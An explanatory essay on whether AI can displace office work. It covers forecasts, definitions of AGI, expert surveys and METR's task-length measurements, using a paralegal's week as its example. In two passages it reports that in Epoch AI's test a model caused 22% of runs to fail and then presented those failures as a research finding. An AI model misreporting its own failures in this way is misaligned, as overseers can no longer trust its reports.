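# Which capabilities AI systems need to perform economically valuable work at scale

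## What a forecast of displaced labour assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that employers pay people to do, such as writing software, drafting contracts and answering customers. Economists, AI companies and governments disagree about whether AI will take over enough of this work to leave many people without jobs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that published forecasts of the effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic, and are hard to compare because forecasters start from different frameworks.

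One of the best-known forecasts comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as saying in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

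Amodei has since restated the forecast several times. He repeated the figure of one half in a January 2026 essay (reported in Fortune, 2026). By May he was giving a milder version, in which if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes the accompanying caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may cause "big disruption". In June he again wrote of "significant enduring job loss" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

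Then in July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had so far had no significant effect on the US labour market, and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated this as a rebuttal of Amodei's forecast. It only partly rebuts the forecast, since McCrory was describing the present and the near future, and Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. The forecast is also hard to judge right or wrong. It uses the word "could" without giving a probability, and half of entry-level jobs might disappear without unemployment reaching 10–20%, because people who lose one kind of job may find another.

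### Tasks, jobs and a paralegal's week

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract clause. Many tests and forecasts use the bundles listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model that Korinek and colleagues built, uses a nurse as its example. AI may automate the charting of her patients' vital signs, meaning that it completes the task to the required standard and no person does any part of it. AI may also augment her work by helping her draft discharge instructions, in which case she still does part of the task and is responsible for the result. She still bathes patients entirely by herself, and she may gain a new task, such as checking how well an AI system triages.

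A paralegal, who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, is a better example for office work. A 2025 Axios article quotes Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, who said AI is breaking the first rung of the career ladder for workers including junior paralegals. The table shows a plausible week in a litigation practice, with invented hours.

| Task | Finished result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review documents for relevance and legal privilege | A sorted set, with privileged documents held back | 12 |
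| Draft routine papers and contract clauses | A draft the lawyer can sign | 8 |
| Look up law and check citations | A memo in which every citation is real and current | 5 |
| Gather facts from clients, witnesses and records offices | A full account with the records attached | 5 |
| File papers with the court and track deadlines | A filing the court accepts, on time | 4 |
| Keep the case file in order | A file in which colleagues can find any exhibit | 3 |
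| Support the lawyer at hearings | The right exhibit at the right moment | 3 |

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up all seven of the paralegal's tasks except gathering facts from people and helping at hearings, the paralegal's exposure would be five in seven, or 71%. Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour in an occupation because AI does the work, whether employers lay people off or never hire them. An occupation can have high exposure and no displacement, as would happen if paralegals used AI to handle more cases and employers still needed as many of them.

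Researchers at Anthropic looked for displacement in the most exposed quarter of US occupations. Fortune (2026) reported in March that their data would have clearly shown a doubling of unemployment there, from 3% to 6%, and that no such doubling had happened. This is decent evidence against mass layoffs. It is weaker evidence on entry-level work, because US statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. Axios expected employers to cut hiring first, by not opening new posts or refilling old ones, and to replace existing staff later.

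Whether AI automates or augments work also depends on whose job you consider. A lawyer is already responsible for the paralegal's document review. If an AI system does the review and the lawyer still checks a sample, AI has augmented the lawyer, but the paralegal has lost twelve hours of work.

### The chain of conditions

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images in response to an input. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems.

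Axios defined an agent in 2025 as AI that does the work of humans "instantly, indefinitely and exponentially cheaper". Under that definition most of the argument is over before it starts, because ability, supply and cost are all part of the meaning of the word. Taken apart, a forecast that AI will displace paralegals needs seven things to hold:

1. A system can do the task to the standard an employer expects.
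2. It does so reliably, and not just on a good day.
3. People who use it in practice bring out the ability that it has, with suitable tools, instructions and computing budget (researchers call this elicitation).
4. It costs less than a person, including the cost of checking and correcting its work.
5. Enough of it is available, which means enough chips and electricity.
6. The employer is able to use it and is allowed to.
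7. The person's other tasks do not keep the job in being.

The Axios article predicted that companies will shift from humans to machines once the technology reaches "a human efficacy level". That goes directly from the first step on the list to the last, and there is evidence that one step can happen without the next.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on work that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had handed it in, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. In a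 pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test.

One task did meet the standard, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped charts from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The automation is probably only partial because the model still fails sometimes, so somebody has to check the chart.

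Checking the machine's work also adds to its cost. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, each instance of a task goes to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. If a person earns *w* an hour and reviews *a* contracts in that time, and a machine costs *r* an hour and reviews *b*, the machine is used when *r*/*b* is less than *w*/*a*. A paralegal who costs $40 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time costs $20 a contract. If an AI review costs $3 and needs twenty minutes of a paralegal's checking, the total is about $16, which is still cheaper than having the paralegal do the review. With thirty minutes of checking, the total rises to $23, which is more expensive.

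Firms' use of AI lags behind interest in it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but the share deploying agents was in single digits in nearly all business functions. The 88% includes firms whose staff consult a chatbot, but generally only agents could take over a paralegal's filing and deadlines.

Amodei's own statements differ most on the last condition. Suppose AI takes over document review and drafting, which take up 20 of the paralegal's 40 hours. A firm with four paralegals then has 80 hours of paralegal work left each week, enough for two people. If cheaper legal work brings in twice as many cases, there is enough work for all four. In general, when AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep the same number of people busy. For the 90% in Amodei's May remark, the factor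 is ten. Some markets might absorb ten times as much of a service at a lower price, but it is harder to believe that most would, especially within a few years.

McCrory's observation that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any job in O*NET therefore does not rule out job losses. In the firm with four paralegals, two lose their positions even though AI has not taken over any complete job. Employers have some choice about whether to cut staff. As Anthropic (2026) wrote in a June policy framework, a firm can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same number.

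### What happens when the conditions multiply

As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster gives each of the seven conditions an 80% chance of holding for paralegals by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied this kind of reasoning to a more demanding milestone: a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than human labour costs. They split the path into software, hardware and political steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied these to get a 0.4% chance of reaching the milestone by 2043.

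Multiplying the seven probabilities is correct only if each is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Otherwise, a common cause can make the result wrong. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast and a 25% chance that it is slow. Each condition has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it is slow. Each still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80, but the chance that all seven hold is now 52% instead of 21%. Such common causes are easy to find. A more capable model tends to make fewer mistakes and need less careful prompting, and large savings give firms a reason to reorganise and investors a reason to fund data centres.

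Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated their probabilities as conditional, so the formal objection doesn't apply to them. But conditional probabilities are hard to judge. To estimate the last one, a forecaster has to picture a world in which every earlier step has succeeded, one with very impressive AI, and raise the estimate to match. People may well not raise it enough. The number of steps also affects the total. A forecaster who splits one 80% step into two and gives each half 80% lowers the total by a fifth without any new evidence.

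Dependence between the conditions can also make displacement less likely. If every employer wants the same chips at once, the price of AI labour rises. Governments may also step in. Under its June framework, Anthropic would support regulation to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached around 10%. Early job losses would then make the sixth condition less likely to hold for the remaining jobs.

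Most of the conditions are matters of degree. AI reviews some contracts while people review others, and its cost varies between firms. Korinek and colleagues therefore use quantities as inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, the gain per task, the share of use that automates work, and the number of new human tasks for each automated one. They also include frictions, such as the difficulty a software engineer would have in becoming an electrician. They do not assign probabilities to the three resulting scenarios. The figures below, for the US in 2030, are from their paper and from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

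| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Up by 0.1 point |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% |

In the middle row's scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030. Knowledge workers are about 62% of the workforce, so AI could do roughly 31% of all work, but it does only 12%.

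Amodei's 10–20% unemployment appears only in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's guide. That scenario assumes that AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, does nearly all of them without help and creates essentially no new tasks. It also assumes fast adoption and probably AI systems that improve themselves. The model leaves out recessions and the loss of spending when people lose their jobs, so the same assumptions could produce higher unemployment than it shows. Employment in knowledge work falls by a little over 20% in the scenario, so half of entry-level jobs would disappear only if the losses fell mainly on newcomers. The model cannot show whether they would, because it treats all knowledge workers as alike.

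## How AGI is defined, and what the definition does to the dates

Many people would count the AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario as AGI, but others use the term for something weaker or much stronger. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, to describe systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

The term AGI is no clearer now. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang,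 chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### What each definition requires

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It is unclear which people this means, whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether AGI would need robots. Knowledge workers are about 62% of the US workforce, so if "most" means more than half of all work, a system with no physical abilities could qualify by outperforming people at about four-fifths of knowledge work (50/62 = 81%). If it means most of the work in every sector, AGI would need robots.

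*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaced the single threshold with levels. A general system reaches a level by performing at least that well on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. "Emerging AGI" matches or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" reaches the median of skilled adults, "Expert AGI" the 90th percentile and "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. Artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone.

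"Skilled adults" here means people who already have the skill in question. A system that drafts contracts better than 99% of the public could still be worse than most lawyers, and would then fall short of "Competent" at that task. This is the right comparison for employment because, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random.

Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set a pass mark, though they expected the mark to be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They proposed five. The gap between narrow and general is important for jobs because a system that matched experts at 40% of office tasks would fall within it and could still put a lot of people out of work.

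*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this by mental abilities rather than by the work people do. It gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

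GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which covers tasks like formatting a balance sheet to the standard colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Because the points are added together, a system could score 90% without any such memory. A paralegal with that profile would know a lot of law but would have to relearn the case every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score does not directly predict automation.

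*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, also uses ten mental faculties but reports them as a profile, so a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another. It would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, an easier group to beat than the skilled adults in the 2023 levels.

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could do a remote employee's whole job if an employer gave it that employee's accounts and instructions. The requirement to do the whole job makes this definition demanding. A system that did everything a remote paralegal does except phone witnesses would not qualify.

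Mollick (2026) used a narrower definition of AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his review of Anthropic's latest model. He asked whether the model was "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

| Definition | Computer work or all work | Tasks or whole occupations | Human comparison | Does cost count? | Does adoption count? |
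|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | All work with economic value, though perhaps not physical work | Unclear | Unclear | No | Disputed |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Non-physical | Most tasks | Median skilled adult | No | No |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Neither: mental abilities | Short tests of each ability | Well-educated adult | No | No |
| Drop-in remote worker | Work done remotely | Whole jobs | An employee good enough to keep | No | No |
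| Mollick's definition | Computer | Most tasks | Most experts | No | No |

One entry is "disputed" because Morris and colleagues think a definition based on economic value implies that the system has to be deployed. Apart from that, all five definitions are about ability, so they cover the first of the seven conditions for displacement and partly the second, reliability. Job losses could therefore come later than AGI, if AI is expensive or firms are slow to adopt it. They could also come earlier, as they did in the firm with four paralegals, where AI took over only document review and drafting.

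### How the wording moves the forecasts

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

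The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task, and in 2116 for every occupation.

This is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, or are close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap, but they list some possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have been thinking of adoption, despite the instructions. Finally, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

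*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the 2016 survey, where researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away but expected machines to manage every task much sooner. One plausible explanation is that naming a job reminds people of its awkward parts in a way that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, a forecast about tasks is not a reliable substitute for a forecast about jobs, even when one logically implies the other.

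The 2023 survey also suggests that definitions don't explain all the differences between forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance of reaching a milestone by certain years, and the other half for the years at which the chance would reach certain levels. Both groups were given the same definition of machines that can do every task, but the 50% date was 34 years away with the first format and 17 with the second.

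The survey is now three years old, and some of its forecasts have already proved far too slow. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A more recent set of dates comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in April and May 2026. The results are in Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June. The panel's milestone is a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

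- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. These dates are for when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, if that ever happens. The institute first asked for the probability that it would happen before 2100, and the median answer was 80% in both groups.

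Leaving out the condition makes AGI look closer than the panel thinks it is. The experts give the condition an 80% chance of being met and, if it is met, AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which implies an overall chance of roughly 40% by then. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. That happens around 2057, midway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

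The cost criterion is loose. If a paralegal costs $40 an hour, a system that cost $200 for the same work would meet the criterion, but hardly any employer would buy it. The ability criterion is strict because of the word "every". A system that beat nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers would fail if it were only average as a therapist. The milestone could therefore come long after large job losses in some occupations, or before AI is cheap enough to cause any.

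A footnote in the published results describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top" is stricter than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority of tasks" is looser than 90% of the tasks in every occupation. It is unclear whether any panellists had this version in mind when they answered.

The year 2047 appears in both the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel, but this is a coincidence, because the two use different milestones. The survey's milestone requires machines to do physical tasks as well and to be cheaper than people, while the panel's requires neither.

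Differing definitions also don't explain all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies arguably the central question as an empirical one, whether existing kinds of model can reach AGI with more computing power and data or whether a fundamentally new approach is needed. Even with the definition fixed, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Other forecasters avoid the word AGI and instead predict when AI research will be automated.

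### Judging the systems of late 2026

Some definitions of AGI are easy enough that AI already meets them. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined the first of four stages of AGI as software that, among other things, acts effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* judges that GPT-6 Astra has reached this stage. That may well be right, but it implies little about jobs, because someone still has to supervise the system closely.

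Mollick's definition is nearly met. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 a small keyboard that has light-up keys and no public instructions. From one prompt, it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games for them. He also asked it for a business that would make $20,000 a year. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and designed a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. He thought this would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether it could run the business, and doubted that it could do so consistently without help.

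The third test was to rebuild a famously hard literature course as a website. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Mollick had to find each one himself. He uses the term "jagged AGI" for a system that is expert at much of a task but well below human level at other parts.

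"Competent AGI" is also nearly met, though here the evidence conflicts. The best evidence for it is the ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on games without instructions, where players must discover the rules and the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. However, those players were members of the public, and the games are much tidier than office work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it.

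Epoch AI's test is evidence on the other side. Nearly all the work fell short of what the staff would accept, and GPT-6 Astra reported failures it had caused as a finding. Morris and colleagues consider knowing when something has gone wrong one of the essential abilities, so this misreporting matters more than an ordinary mistake. Current systems clearly do not meet the definition of "Expert AGI", although they reach that level on some tasks.

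AGI has probably not arrived by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either. Their published scores end with GPT-5, at 57%, and newer models would surely do better. But Forrester notes that Astra lost what it had learned during the games when the run ended. If it still scores zero for storing long-term memories, its total cannot be higher than 90%.

AI systems do not yet meet the "drop-in remote worker" definition for most jobs, and they come closest in software. The newsletter Latent Space tried Astra on training models, labelling data and fixing failed runs, and called it a fully capable AI engineer at about $6 an hour. At 33 tokens (pieces of text) a second, an hour uses about 119,000 tokens, which cost $5.94 at $50 per million. OpenAI gave the testers generous early access, and they reported their own experience without comparing Astra with engineers doing the same work. They also chose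 the projects and judged the results, which is part of an engineer's job.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, since AI engineering is a small part of all valuable work. There is no good evidence that any public system outperforms people at most of the rest, though Brockman may have had something else in mind when he spoke of the AGI era. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is clearly unmet. It covers every non-physical occupation, so failing at one is enough to miss it, and Fable 5.1 did unacceptable work when Epoch AI tested it on Epoch's own research jobs. Epoch did not test Fable 5.2, but it seems unlikely that one update was enough for the model to beat nine researchers in ten.

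### Should the definition be about work or about minds?

The argument for an economic definition of AGI is that it measures what people want to know. An employer doesn't care whether a system has good working memory if the contract it drafts is correct. Economic value also provides a yardstick, which Morris and colleagues count as a strength of OpenAI's definition.

Morris and colleagues have two main objections to defining AGI by the economically valuable work it does. First, some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Second, if AGI has to be doing the work already, a law that keeps AI out of courtrooms would count as evidence that AI lacks ability. The first objection matters little to a forecast of job losses. The second is easy to answer if AGI is defined by whether a system *could* substitute for labour, as they suggest.

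A harder problem is that work loses economic value once AI can do it cheaply, as document review would if AI did it for a few dollars. The work that is still valuable would then be whatever AI does badly, so AI might never outperform people at most valuable work, however many jobs it had taken. Fixing the list of work in advance solves this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, set its milestone as AI doing more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

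The argument for a cognitive definition is that it helps explain failures. A list of rejected work shows that a model is not good enough, but a score of zero for long-term memory suggests why, and which other jobs the model will struggle with for the same reason. Researchers can also run the tests before any firm has tried the system. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a model may complete a general task by compensating for a missing ability, which a targeted test should reveal.

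The main reply is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as an unresolved issue. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that scores of this kind can show which model is better but not by how much, since a small gain on a test can be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that AI was a little over halfway to AGI in 2025, and the last ten points might take a month or a decade.

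Intelligence tests predict people's job performance fairly well despite the same flaws, but a good score may not imply the same things about a machine. An employer hiring a paralegal can assume that every applicant will remember last week, whereas a machine can have full marks in mathematics and none in memory. For forecasts of displacement, an economic definition with a fixed list of work and a realistic limit on cost is more useful than a test of mental faculties. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to measure mental faculties, concede that such tests cannot replace trials on real workflows, and that the trials are what can help predict economic effects.

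## Completing long tasks, and completing them reliably

A paralegal may spend five hours on one legal memo, and a system that can only do the first twenty minutes of that work is not much use to the firm. The best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's famous chart of its results often mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

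### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation now produces it:

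1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The model attempts the same tasks six times each, with a scaffold that gives it tools. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones in case the model won the points without doing the work.
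3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

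For example, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, cites METR's estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% chance of completing a 59-minute task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task. With *t* in minutes, those estimates correspond to an α of about 4.1 and a β of about 0.7, so the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The odds are even at one hour, 2 to 1 at half an hour and 4 to 1 (80%) at a quarter of an hour. The model has about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

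The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent only a fraction of that time. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. As METR explains, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The paralegal's twelve hours of document review is likewise a short task repeated many times, whereas the legal memo is a long task.

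### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. A revised version of their paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

By January 2026 METR needed harder tests, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised suite with 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On this suite the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some estimates changed a lot even though the models had not. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours.

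In the same month, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI system at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. This was her median estimate, and she gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

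The estimate that overtook her forecast was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. She also pointed to the raw results. Of the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

METR published its latest figures on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that need judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

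The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's first prediction of 24 hours and far from her later one of 100. But she was forecasting performance on the older kind of task, so the figure doesn't show which prediction was better. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the best models to about 68 hours by November. Either the new tasks are harder than older tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. The same calculation gives 30 hours if it starts from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval.

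### What happens at 80% and 99%

METR uses a success rate of 50% because it is the easiest to estimate, but few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Ord proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at other rates. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes again measured in human working time. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

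*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for *t* gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *p*, which is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). For a horizon of 27 hours the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
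|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

So the same agent could be described as able to do three days' work or 23 minutes' work, depending on how often it is allowed to fail.

One explanation for a constant failure rate is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and a failure in any of them spoils the result. Suppose an AI system had a 27-hour horizon in legal work, and a paralegal takes five minutes to review each document. By Ord's formula, the system would get 99.8% of documents right. But twelve hours of review is 144 documents, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.5^(12/27), or about 73%. If one mistake can mean sending a privileged document to the other side, a firm would not want to take that risk every week.

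An agent is much more reliable if it can catch and fix its own mistakes. If the system found and fixed three-quarters of its errors, its chance of a clean batch would rise from 74% to 93%. Kwa and colleagues think greater reliability and being better at adapting to mistakes are among the main reasons horizons have grown.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises experiments in which earlier errors made errors on later steps more likely in models that answer without reasoning first. One reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. Simply telling a model to reconsider its answer is a risky remedy, because it may change a correct answer to a wrong one.

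METR has measured 80% horizons directly, which makes it possible to check Ord's formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on that model. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR then fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Even after a 20% reduction, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas Ord's formula predicts a ratio of about three.

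Ord's formula fitted the early models reasonably well, but it now seems to overestimate the 80% horizon. If the ratio of 11 between the 50% and 80% horizons applied to the newest models, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 2.5 hours at 80%, rather than the 8.7 hours the formula gives.

### Do agents get safer as they go along?

A large gap between the two horizons means that success declines only gradually as tasks get longer. Ord changed his mind in 2026 because of this pattern. He concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, rather than staying constant, so an agent that has survived the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start.

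Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 5 hours. At a length of 10 hours, the agent completes 93% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. At 20 hours, it completes 87% and 6%, or 47% overall. If all tasks had the same half-life, doubling the length would have cut success from 59% to 35%. The agent's failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task.

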